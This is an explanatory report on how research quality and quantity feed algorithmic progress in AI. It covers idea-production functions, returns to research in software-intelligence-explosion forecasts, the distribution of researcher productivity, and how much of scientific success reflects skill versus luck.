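# Research quality and research quantity as inputs to algorithmic progress in AI

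## What counts as research input to algorithmic progress?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in methods, code and data that yields more AI capability from the same computing power, or compute. It is one of the two main sources of better AI systems, along with more compute. A developer trains a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. A better algorithm reaches the same quality of prediction with less compute.

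*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. It reports that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the text-prediction score of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700. Efficiency on this measure therefore rose 700-fold, with training time halving about every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the same pace. It used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months.

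The gain depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a total gain of only about eightfold from all the innovations it tested, measured at the level of performance that a very small run reaches (about 10^15 arithmetic operations). The baseline was the LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the transformer. "Software has doubled" therefore means a doubling at a particular scale and on a particular test.

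### Ideas as the output of a production function

Economists who study growth treat new ideas much as they treat steel or wheat, as the output of a production function: a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Most work on AI progress borrows the version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. In its simplest form, with L for the research input, it reads:

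growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × L^λ

A is the level of software, here algorithmic efficiency, and its growth rate is its percentage improvement per year. L is the amount of research at a given time, in the simplest case the number of researchers. θ is a constant that sets how productive research in the field is overall.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use 0.6 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

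The exponent β governs how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Davidson and Houlden assume a central value of 0.25, so after each doubling of A the same researchers make progress about 16% more slowly. If β were 0 and λ were 1, the formula would reduce to Paul Romer's 1990 model of growth, in which a fixed number of researchers sustains a constant growth rate forever. But in 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors took an ever larger research effort.

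The ratio r = λ/β combines the two effects. If research input and software both grow steadily, the growth rate on the left of the formula is constant, so L^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. Then λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, and r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. This means r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research input. If r exceeds 1, the extra input more than makes up for the rising difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last unless something else, such as more compute, is added from outside.

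Estimates of r fall below, at and above that threshold. For computer vision, Davidson and Houlden start from a figure of about 1.4, which the research group Epoch AI obtained by comparing training efficiency with the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues take both software and research input to be tripling each year, which gives an r of exactly 1. They also list a newer estimate by Anson Ho, who puts progress at tenfold a year once the training that follows the initial pass over text is included. With the same input growth, that would give an r of about 2.1. The choice of what to count as output can therefore move r across the threshold, and estimates of research input are no more certain.

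### What a headcount leaves out

Suppose two laboratories each employ 1,000 researchers, but one laboratory's researchers are far better at the work. L is 1,000 for both, so the formula gives both the same growth rate. Any difference between them has to go into the constant θ, which nobody measures separately for each laboratory.

A steady difference of this kind has little effect on an estimate of r, because r depends on how fast the input grows and a constant factor drops out. The estimate is biased when average quality changes as the count grows. Suppose that each time a company doubles its staff, each newcomer produces half as much as the average existing researcher. Real research input then rises by half, or 0.58 of a doubling. If software doubles over the same period, a headcount estimate gives an r of 1, but the true figure is about 1.7. If the newcomers were twice as good as the existing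 staff, the true figure would be about 0.6. How much researchers differ is an empirical question, but when r is this close to 1, differences much smaller than a factor of two would be enough to move it across 1 and reverse the forecast.

Spending data can capture researcher quality somewhat better. Bloom and his co-authors divided research spending by researchers' wages to get a number of effective researchers. When everyone's pay is divided by the same wage, a researcher who earns twice that wage counts as two people, so the measure reflects quality wherever pay tracks output. Erdil and colleagues cite an objection from the economists Ekerdt and Wu (2023) that the next researcher to join a field may be less productive than the average one already there, and the wage correction may not account for this.

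Public data on AI companies are even cruder. They show total staff growing two- to threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that employee counts don't measure the number of researchers, and ask the companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with separate figures for researchers and engineers. Staff counts also exclude the growing share of the work that AI systems do. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

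A more basic worry is that the right input may be impossible to identify. Someone studying chess programs could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world working on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count grows much faster. Bloom and his co-authors gave up on the falling price of light as a case study because they could not build one research series covering electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. An input measure should at least explain progress better than a model in which research input has no effect (λ = 0). Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure passes this test, which is a good reason not to trust any estimate of r to one decimal place.

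### Choosing experiments and carrying them out

Most AI research proceeds by experiment. A researcher has an idea for a change to the training method, trains one model with the change and one without it, compares the two and decides what to try next. This work has two stages that call for different skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) separates engineering (writing the code, building the infrastructure, overseeing the training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next). Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, make nearly the same distinction between implementation and research taste, by which they mean the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

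Forecasters need the distinction because AI has taken over the two stages at different rates. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, has a milestone called the superhuman coder, a system that outdoes a company's best programmers at implementing experiments but need not match them at having ideas or setting priorities. AI has improved very quickly at implementation. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, so it leaves out the choice of what to work on. Anthropic concludes that carrying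 out an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute.

Experiment compute, the computing power available for research experiments, is the other input that the simple formula omits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to the final training runs of models it released. Davidson and Houlden therefore replace L in the formula with L^α × E^(1−α), where E is experiment compute and α, which they set at 0.5, is the weight on human or AI thinking. Doubling both the researchers and the compute then speeds progress by about 52%, compared with about 23% for doubling the researchers alone. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, the return to research, r, is 2.4 if both inputs grow together and 1.2 if compute stays fixed.

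Multiplying the two inputs relies on a strong assumption, that extra researchers can always make up for missing compute to some degree. If each researcher instead needs a certain amount of compute, as each driver needs a lorry, a laboratory with no spare compute soon gains nothing from more people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula, which gave diverging answers. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

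### How quality can enter

A better researcher may get more done in an hour. Someone who writes and debugs code twice as fast as a colleague can replace two such colleagues, or more than two if λ is below 1, because one person avoids the work of coordinating. This kind of quality is the easiest to convert into quantity, and AI tools have visibly changed it. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

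Choosing better experiments acts like having more compute. Jaffe and Sherburn measure this by how much compute a researcher needs to match a human expert's result. If the expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor and another researcher needs 20, the second has a compute multiplier of 2, which helps as much as chips that run twice as fast. It helps more than adding a second chip of the same speed, because a researcher who runs experiments one after another can learn from each before designing the next. Their benchmark fixes the research problem, so it measures how well researchers design and interpret experiments but not how well they choose problems, which may be the larger part of research taste.

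Research input also includes ideas that others would not have had. Gundlach and colleagues found that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, counted on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from rebalancing model size and the amount of training text. If progress is that concentrated, the people behind a few ideas matter a great deal. Anthropic argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Both can be true, since the first is about the size of the gains and the second is about how researchers spend their time. Neither establishes whether somebody else would have found the transformer a few months later. If so, its inventors' contribution was to bring it forward by those few months.

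In the simple formula, a large enough L produces any growth rate whenever λ is above zero. The formula therefore assumes that enough mediocre researchers can always match a brilliant one, and that there are no ideas ordinary researchers could never reach. Its users seldom defend these assumptions.

The number of ordinary researchers needed to match a better one, if any number is enough, depends on how unequal researchers are, how much of that inequality comes from skill, whether many ordinary people can do what a few exceptional ones do, and what turns talent into results. The same tradeoff now applies to AI systems that do research, because a company can use its compute to run a stronger model or more copies of a weaker one. The quality of these systems may also rise beyond that of any human. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, considers the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic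 progress to be the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop.

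## How unequal is the output of individual researchers?

How many ordinary researchers it would take to match an exceptional one depends first on how much their output differs. The oldest measurements of that difference count papers. In 1926 Alfred Lotka tallied the papers of 6,891 authors listed in the index *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916, and those of physicists listed in a historical reference work. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) summarises his result: the number of people with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one paper, and about 60% of authors have only one. By this rule, for every 100 chemists with a single paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. The 60% also follows from the rule, because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, and 1/1.64 is about 61%.

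Lotka's law is a power law, meaning that the number of people at a given level of output falls as a fixed power of that output. Each doubling of output divides the number of people by four, whether from one paper to two or from 100 to 200.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a simpler rule, that the square root of the number of authors in a field write half of its papers. That is 10 people in a field of 100, and 100 people in a field of 10,000. The rule roughly follows from Lotka's law, but only if Lotka's law holds even for the most prolific authors. In a field of 10,000, Lotka's law gives about 6,000/n people with at least n papers, so the most prolific would have about 6,000. Authors with between n and 2n papers write about the same total number of papers whatever n is, so half of all papers come from authors with more than about 78 papers, the square root of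 6,000. There would be about 78 such authors, close to the 100 that Price's rule gives. But nobody writes 6,000 papers in a field of that size. The mathematician Paul Erdős, famous for his output, wrote or co-wrote 1,475 in his lifetime.

Modern data contradict Price's rule by a wide margin. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) counted the papers that 490,185 researchers published in the top five journals of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. The average field had about 9,100 authors, so Price's rule would give half of the papers to the top 95, or 1%. But the top 1% of the whole sample produced only 10% of the papers, and the top 5% produced 26%. The rule is also inconsistent. If two similar fields of 100 people each have ten people who write half of the papers, then 20 people write half of the combined papers, but the rule predicts 14 for a field of 200.

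Still, the gaps between individuals in these data are large. Almost two-thirds of the researchers had only one paper. A researcher at the 98th percentile had eight, and one at the 99.86th percentile, roughly the top one in 700, had 26.

### Abilities that multiply

Most human performance varies much less than this. In the 100 metres at the 2016 Olympics, for example, the winner finished in 9.81 seconds and the runner-up in 9.89 (*Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*). The physicist William Shockley noticed the contrast between research output and other kinds of performance while managing a research group at Bell Laboratories. He collected the publication records of staff at national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven and published his explanation in 1957. Zener (1968), *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical laboratory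 of the kind Shockley studied. Over four years, more than a third of the staff published nothing, and a very small fraction wrote a major share of the papers. Lotka's data and O'Boyle and Aguinis's data leave out everyone who published nothing, so they understate how unequal output is across a whole staff.

Shockley started from what a scientist has to do to publish a paper:

- find a good problem
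- make progress on it
- recognise a worthwhile result
- decide when to stop and write up
- write adequately
- profit from criticism
- have the determination to submit the paper
- make the changes that the journal or its referees require

A researcher must clear all eight steps to produce a paper. If the steps are independent, the researcher's rate of publication is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each one.

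Suppose a project must clear eight steps to become a paper, and one researcher clears each step two times in three. About one in 26 of that researcher's projects becomes a paper ((2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.04). Someone 50% better at every step never fails, and is therefore about 26 times as productive (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). A researcher who is twice as good as a colleague at only three of the steps, and equal at the other five, publishes eight times as much.

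This model also predicts the shape of the whole distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. So the logarithm of output is roughly normal, which means output is roughly lognormal. Its spread is measured by σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output. When σ is 1, a researcher one standard deviation above the median on the log scale produces about 2.7 times as much as the median researcher, and a researcher two standard deviations above produces about 7.4 times as much.

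The top fraction q produces a share Φ(σ − z) of the total, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which that fraction begins, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. For the top 1%, z is 2.33, so with σ = 1 the share is Φ(−1.33), or about 9%.

| Spread (σ) | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | Output at the 99th percentile, relative to the median |
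|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 22% | 3 times |
| 1 | 9% | 39% | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 20% | 59% | 33 times |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | 105 times |

The journal data that O'Boyle and Aguinis collected fit a σ of about 1, which means the top 1% of researchers write about 9% of the papers and the top 5% write about 26%. Output can vary this much without large differences on any one factor. If output is the product of eight independent factors, and one standard deviation on each raises output by 42%, σ is 1. If every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.3, the same 42% gives a σ of about 1.8.

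Larger databases can show much more inequality. *Productivity of a Scientist* cites a study of more than 15 million scientists between 1996 and 2011. Those who published at least one paper every year made up fewer than 1% of the total but produced 41.7% of all papers. A lognormal distribution gives its top 1% that share when σ is about 2.1. Much of the gap with the journal data probably arises because a database like this includes both people who wrote one paper as students and people who spent 16 years in research.

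The factor of 25 overstates what Shockley's mechanism implies about discovery, because only the first three steps on the list concern the research and the other five concern getting it into print. Someone 50% better at only those three steps is 3.4 times as productive. The model also assumes that the abilities multiply. A lognormal distribution in the data does not prove this, since other processes can produce the same shape.

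Shockley also observed in *Productivity of a Scientist* that pay does not multiply as output does, and that the best-paid employees earn at most 50 to 100% more than their peers. Wage-adjusted research spending therefore undercounts the best researchers, because someone who produces as much as ten colleagues but earns twice as much as one counts as only two people.

### How heavy is the tail?

A lognormal distribution and a power law can look alike over most of their range but differ greatly for the most productive researchers. In a lognormal with σ = 1, about one researcher in 94 produces at least ten times the median, one in 730 at least 20 times and one in 8,900 at least 40 times, so each doubling reduces the number of researchers by a larger factor than the last. Under Lotka's law, which is a power law, each doubling halves the number. Among a million researchers, the lognormal puts the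 best at a little over 100 times the median, whereas Lotka's law puts the best at about 600,000 papers. An estimate of how many ordinary researchers equal the best one can therefore change by a factor of thousands depending on the choice of curve.

The two shapes can come from similar processes. Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, prove that when the number of factors in a product is itself random, the product can tend to a power law. Suppose that everyone's output is 1 in the first round of a career and doubles in each later round, and that half of the people drop out after each round. Half of the original group reach 2, a quarter reach 4 and an eighth reach 8, so the number who reach any level is inversely proportional to it, as in Lotka's law. Everyone in their model has the same ability, so differences in output come only from luck.

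O'Boyle and Aguinis argued for the power law. They tested whether a normal distribution or a Pareto distribution (the standard form of the power law) better fitted each of 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The Pareto distribution fitted better in 186. In a sample of 25,006 agricultural researchers, the normal distribution predicts that about 35 would have more than 9.5 papers, but 460 had ten or more. However, O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only these two distributions, and a lognormal would also have fitted data like these better than the normal. Their result is therefore strong evidence against a normal distribution but weak evidence for a power law.

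Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that much of the skew comes from the way O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They set seven conditions for a fair measure. It must:

- reflect behaviour
- combine several behaviours
- include the full range of performers
- include the full range of performance
- cover a fixed period
- compare similar jobs
- be free of distortion by people's motives

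In data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, measures that came closer to these conditions fitted a normal distribution better. The objection is a fair criticism of the journal data, which mix students with professors and leave out everyone who never published in a top-five journal. But adding up several behaviours pushes any measure towards a normal distribution, as summing generally does. If the steps of research multiply together to produce results, a measure that adds them understates the inequality in results. The conditions are therefore more useful to a manager judging conduct than to a forecaster who wants to know who produces the ideas.

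In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, one of whom had worked on the original study, repeated the test with more candidate distributions, comparing seven on 229 samples. A pure power law was the likely best fit in only 2% of the samples and a lognormal in 6%. In 75%, the likely best fit was either an exponential distribution or a power law with a cutoff, which behaves like a power law up to a certain level of output and then falls away quickly. They attribute these shapes to people accumulating output at different steady rates, without the sudden jumps they associate with a pure power law.

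The retest is less decisive than its 75% suggests. The statistical comparison alone left 59% of the samples without a clear winner. Joo and colleagues broke the ties with two simplicity rules, one of which favors distributions that can take fewer shapes. They class the lognormal as flexible, so it loses ties decided by that rule. In agriculture, for example, both the lognormal and the power law with a cutoff survived the statistical tests, and the rule picked the latter. They defend the rules with simulated data, in which the full procedure found the true distribution 91% of the time, compared with 58% without the last rule. The lognormal did best among researchers, winning outright in nine research fields, including mathematics and statistics.

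Other data on researchers also show a tail that is heavy but lighter than a power law's. *Productivity of a Scientist* shows a lognormal curve fitted to the papers of more than three million authors in INSPECT, a database of scientific and technical literature, from 1969 to 2004. Delabays and Tyloo (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, counted each author's papers within each of 14 journals and rejected a pure power law for all 14. A power law with a cutoff fit three of them acceptably, and the lognormal fit all 14 poorly. They explain the shape by combining cumulative advantage, in which people who have already published in a journal are more likely to do so again, with the finite length of careers. Because they counted papers within single journals, their results don't rule out a lognormal for researchers' total output. The results do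 support the explanation that Price's rule fails because careers are too short to produce the most extreme outputs a power law predicts.

The spread also depends on whom one compares. Joo and colleagues note that a normal distribution can describe the number of papers published by untenured industrial psychologists in research-oriented departments. The universities hire people with similar training and dismiss those who publish too little, which cuts off the bottom of the distribution. Output was also normally distributed, or nearly so, in most of the bank-teller samples. A σ estimated from everyone who has ever published is therefore a poor guide to the differences within one carefully selected laboratory.

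### The 10x programmer

The often-quoted claim in software engineering that the best programmers are ten or more times as productive as others goes back to an experiment that Sackman, Erikson and Grant published in 1968. They designed the experiment to test whether programmers debugged faster when working directly at a computer terminal than when submitting jobs and waiting for the output. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one for algebra and one for finding a path through a maze. On the algebra program, the slowest took 170 hours to debug and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1.

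Later critics, among them Lutz Prechelt in 1999, objected to how that ratio was obtained. It compares programmers across both working conditions, so part of the gap comes from the use of terminals. Some participants wrote in a high-level language and others in machine-level code, which takes longer to write. Each person also attempted each problem only once, so the ratio cannot distinguish slow programmers from those who had a bad week.

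The choice of comparison matters just as much. The ratio of best to worst grows with the size of the group, even if the variation between people stays the same. With σ = 0.5, the best of 12 people typically outperforms the worst by a factor of about five, and the best of 100 by about 12. The best-to-worst ratio is also a poor guide to the top-to-median ratio, which compares the best researcher's contribution with the middle one's. If the logarithm of speed is distributed symmetrically, the top-to-median ratio is about the square root of the best-to-worst ratio, so a best-to-worst ratio of 28 to 1 implies a top-to-median ratio of about 5 to 1.

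Prechelt suggested comparing the median of the fastest quarter with the median of the slowest quarter, a ratio that one very slow person cannot distort. A ratio of three corresponds to a σ of just under 0.5, and the top 1% would then do about 3% of the work.

Task time leaves out most of what a researcher contributes. The experimenters chose the problem, so participants could not gain by picking a better one, and a quickly written program that others cannot maintain counts the same as a good one. The experiment also covers only the engineering side of research, where AI has already taken over much of the work.

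### What papers, citations and patents leave out

Paper counts give a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough. They also mix people whose fields publish at very different rates. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, American faculty published an average of 1.2 papers in five years in history departments and 10.5 in chemistry departments. Some laboratory technicians are named on more than a hundred papers but are not regarded as the source of the ideas. In physics, Delabays and Tyloo found unusually many authors with certain paper counts, which they attribute to the very large teams behind two experiments at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. People who share a name are also hard to tell apart in databases.

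Counting only journal papers is most misleading for computer science, the field closest to AI, because computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. When US News ranked computer science departments in 2017 from journal publications alone, the Computing Research Association called the result "nonsense". O'Boyle and Aguinis also counted only journal papers, and their computer science sample has 3,597 authors with an average of 1.45 papers each. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how unequal output is in the field.

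Citation counts are an attempt to weigh papers by importance, and they are more concentrated among researchers than paper counts are. The fewer than 1% of scientists who published every year accounted for 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations, about twice their share of all papers. But citations also attract more citations, and Klebanov and Kuvaeva show that this effect can produce a heavy-tailed distribution of citations even among papers by equally able authors. A citation count may therefore exaggerate the difference between two papers, and it doesn't measure how soon someone else would have found the same result. *Productivity of a Scientist* reports that great scientists tend to publish a lot, but that most people who publish a lot make no lasting contribution.

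Patent counts leave out discoveries that cannot be patented and those that companies prefer to keep secret. They also don't reflect the enormous differences in value between patents. AI companies neither publish nor patent many of their best methods, so estimates of how unequal their researchers' output is have to come from other evidence.

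## How much of that difference is skill and how much is luck?

A researcher can have a better record than a colleague because of greater skill, better luck, or an early success that brought money and attention and made later successes easier. When a company hires someone for a strong record, only the skill is certain to carry over.

### The Q model

The best-known attempt to separate skill from luck comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They measured a paper's impact by the citations it received in its first ten years, and treated it as a product:

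impact = Q × p

Q is a fixed number for each scientist. The other factor, p, is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Sinatra and colleagues interpret p as the potential of the project the scientist happened to choose, and Q as the scientist's ability to realize that potential. On the same project, a scientist with a Q of 6 gets three times as many citations as one with a Q of 2. Like Shockley's product of abilities, the model multiplies its factors, and both are roughly lognormal in the data.

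The logarithm of a paper's impact is log Q plus log p. Over many papers, the log p terms average out to a constant, about 0.92 in the physics data. A scientist's estimated Q is therefore the geometric mean of their citation counts divided by e^0.92, or about 2.5. A scientist with ten papers of 20 citations each has a Q of about 8. If one of the ten had received 2,000 citations instead, the ordinary average would rise from 20 to 218, but Q would rise only to about 12.6, so a high Q requires many well-cited papers.

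Sinatra and colleagues fitted the model to 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years in the *Physical Review* journals. For 823 of them who had at least 50 papers, they estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of each career. In 95% of cases the two estimates differed by no more than would be expected by chance. Ranking physicists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, number of papers or most-cited paper.

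### When the best paper comes

Sinatra and colleagues also found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in physics for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning chemistry late in life, after Yale had made him retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but that pattern comes from how many papers they write at each age. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same.

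This rule implies that a scientist's ability to produce a well-cited paper changes little over a career. It doesn't show how much that ability differs between scientists, so it isn't evidence that success in science is random. If one player rolls a die numbered 1 to 6 and another rolls a die numbered 3 to 8, each player's highest roll is equally likely to come at any point in the game, even though the second player has the better die.

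To test whether Q, the model's parameter for a scientist's ability, differs between scientists, Sinatra and colleagues tried a version of the model without it, in which every paper draws its impact from a single pool. In that version, prolific scientists have bigger hits only because they publish more papers. Only the version with Q reproduced how the size of a scientist's biggest hit rises with the number of papers.

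### How large is luck's share?

In the physics data, the variance of log p is 0.93 and the variance of log Q is 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation in the impact of single papers. A physicist at the 99th percentile of Q gets about 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist, while a project at the 99th percentile of p gets about 9.4 times as many as the median project.

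Luck matters much less over a whole career, because good and bad luck average out. In the average of n papers, the variance due to luck falls to 0.93/n, while the variance due to Q stays at 0.21. Q therefore accounts for about half of the variation between scientists' averages after four or five papers, and 82% after 20.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2020) applied the model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science. Luck's share of the variation in single works ranged only from about 50% in classical music to 55% in space science and astronomy. Theoretical computer science, the closest of the 28 to AI research, was near the low end, at 52%.

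These shares are less certain than their narrow range suggests. For physics, the fitted values in the supplement to the preprint by Janosov and colleagues give a luck share of 54%, compared with 82% in the earlier study, even though the two studies use the same model and share an author. The supplement's values for psychology, which is not among the 28 fields, give 73%. Luck plausibly accounts for somewhere between half and four-fifths of the variation in single works.

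A study of programmers found a similar pattern. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) measured the impact of a person's contribution to a software project by how many other packages came to depend on it. In the main analysis of about 14,000 careers, a stable personal factor explained about 25% of the variation in impact. The same factor accounted for about a fifth of the tendency for one success to follow another, and momentum that faded over time accounted for the rest. But without the years that had interpolated data, that fifth became a third or even the whole, so the division between lasting ability and momentum remains unsettled. The release of ChatGPT made no detectable difference to the stable factor's share.

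### Hot streaks

The Q model holds Q constant, so evidence of momentum is a problem for it. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They confirmed that each person's best work comes at a random point in their career, but found that the best and second-best works tend to come close together. Scientists' two best works were 1.57 times as likely to be back to back as chance would predict.

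Liu and colleagues explain this with a model in which each person has a usual level of performance and a higher one for a limited period, called a hot streak. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and about two-thirds of those had only one. A streak typically lasted four or five years, about a fifth of a career. It began at a random point, which is why the best paper also appears at random. During their streaks, scientists published better-cited papers but not more of them.

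The cause of these streaks is unknown. Liu and colleagues mention that a researcher may come across one groundbreaking idea that yields several papers, or that a collaboration may go well for a few years. They tested versions of the model in which performance rises or falls gradually, and none fitted as well as the version in which a streak starts and ends suddenly. An employer who hires a scientist at the end of a streak will probably see the work return to its usual level.

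### Extreme success from ordinary talent

Some researchers think that even a stable Q exaggerates the role of ability. The most quoted argument for luck is a simulation in *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018). It places 1,000 simulated people at fixed random points on a square grid and gives each a talent between 0 and 1, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone starts with 10 units of success. Over a 40-year working life, simulated in 80 six-month steps, 500 events move at random across the grid, half of them lucky and half unlucky. An unlucky event halves the success of anyone it reaches, while a lucky event doubles it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

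Success ends up concentrated in a few people. In one typical run, the 20 most successful people held 44% of all success. The most successful person had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average, and finished with 2,560 units. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units, less than a tenth of the starting amount. Over 100 runs, people with a talent above 0.8 came first only 3% of the time. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that luck matters more than talent in reaching very high levels of success.

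Like Klebanov and Kuvaeva's model, the simulation produces a heavy tail without large differences in talent. But talent has very little influence under its rules. It does not affect how many opportunities people meet, how much they gain from one or how well they avoid misfortune. Pluchino and colleagues count having an innovative idea as a lucky event, so someone who has more good ideas is luckier by definition, although in research having good ideas is a large part of what most people mean by talent.

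Only about 2.3% of the simulated people have a talent above 0.8, so the 3% figure means that the most talented come first slightly more often than their numbers would predict. Talent would matter far more if people met more opportunities. In the run that Pluchino and colleagues examined most closely, the average person met 1.35 lucky events in 40 years. Someone with a talent of 0.9 who met twelve would have a 28% chance of using them all, compared with 0.2% for someone with a talent of 0.6. A researcher who runs hundreds of experiments gets far more chances than these simulated people.

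Pluchino and colleagues also used the model to compare ways of funding research. Without funding, 32% of people with a talent above 0.7 ended with more than the 10 units they started with. Giving everyone one unit every five years raised this to 69%, while spending the same total on the most successful tenth raised it only to 34%. However, this measure favors giving small amounts to many people, because it counts any gain as a success. About 16% of people in the model meet no events, so a single unit is enough for each of them to count as a success.

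Simkin's *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) challenged the Q model more directly, with a simulation that leaves out talent. The simulated scientists often copy citations from other papers' reference lists, and are more likely to copy a citation if its author already has many. Simkin simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If every paper's success were independent, the chance that some scientist wrote exactly three would be 0.2%. The simulated citations also closely resembled those that Sinatra and colleagues had attributed to differences in Q.

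In support, Simkin cites a made-up reference in a publisher's template that collected 400 citations, and a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists that includes only six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a mathematics award. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is not on it. Citations still carry some information about achievement, since the list includes about 27% of Abel winners but fewer than 1% of mathematicians. In a follow-up, *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021), Simkin splits Q into true achievement and an unrelated factor, which could be chance or a gift for marketing. All the papers in the simulation appear at the same moment, so it cannot explain why Q stays the same from the first half of a career to the second.

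Sinatra and colleagues accept part of this criticism, noting that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's institution or education instead of ability. Q is best understood as whatever stays with a person throughout a career, including the advantages of a good position.

### Does success breed success?

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of recognition to go to people who already have it. Testing for it is hard because able people also tend to keep succeeding. The best studies compare people or papers that were nearly identical until one of them got lucky.

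*Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) studied life scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research funder. The appointment is prestigious and could improve a scientist's later work, so the researchers looked only at papers published before it. The quality of those papers could no longer change, so any extra citations had to come from the author's new status. They matched more than 3,600 papers by 424 investigators with an equal number by scientists who had not received the honor. Bob Grant reported in *The Scientist* that the investigators' papers received 12% more citations than expected.

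The boost was brief, and it was larger for recent papers, papers in new areas and papers in less prominent journals. Azoulay told MIT News that the effect was stronger where there was more reason to doubt the quality of the science or the scientist. A gain of 12% is small beside the differences in Q, where an increase of one standard deviation raises a paper's citations by about 58%. But the design measures only attention to old work, not what the scientists did with the institute's money.

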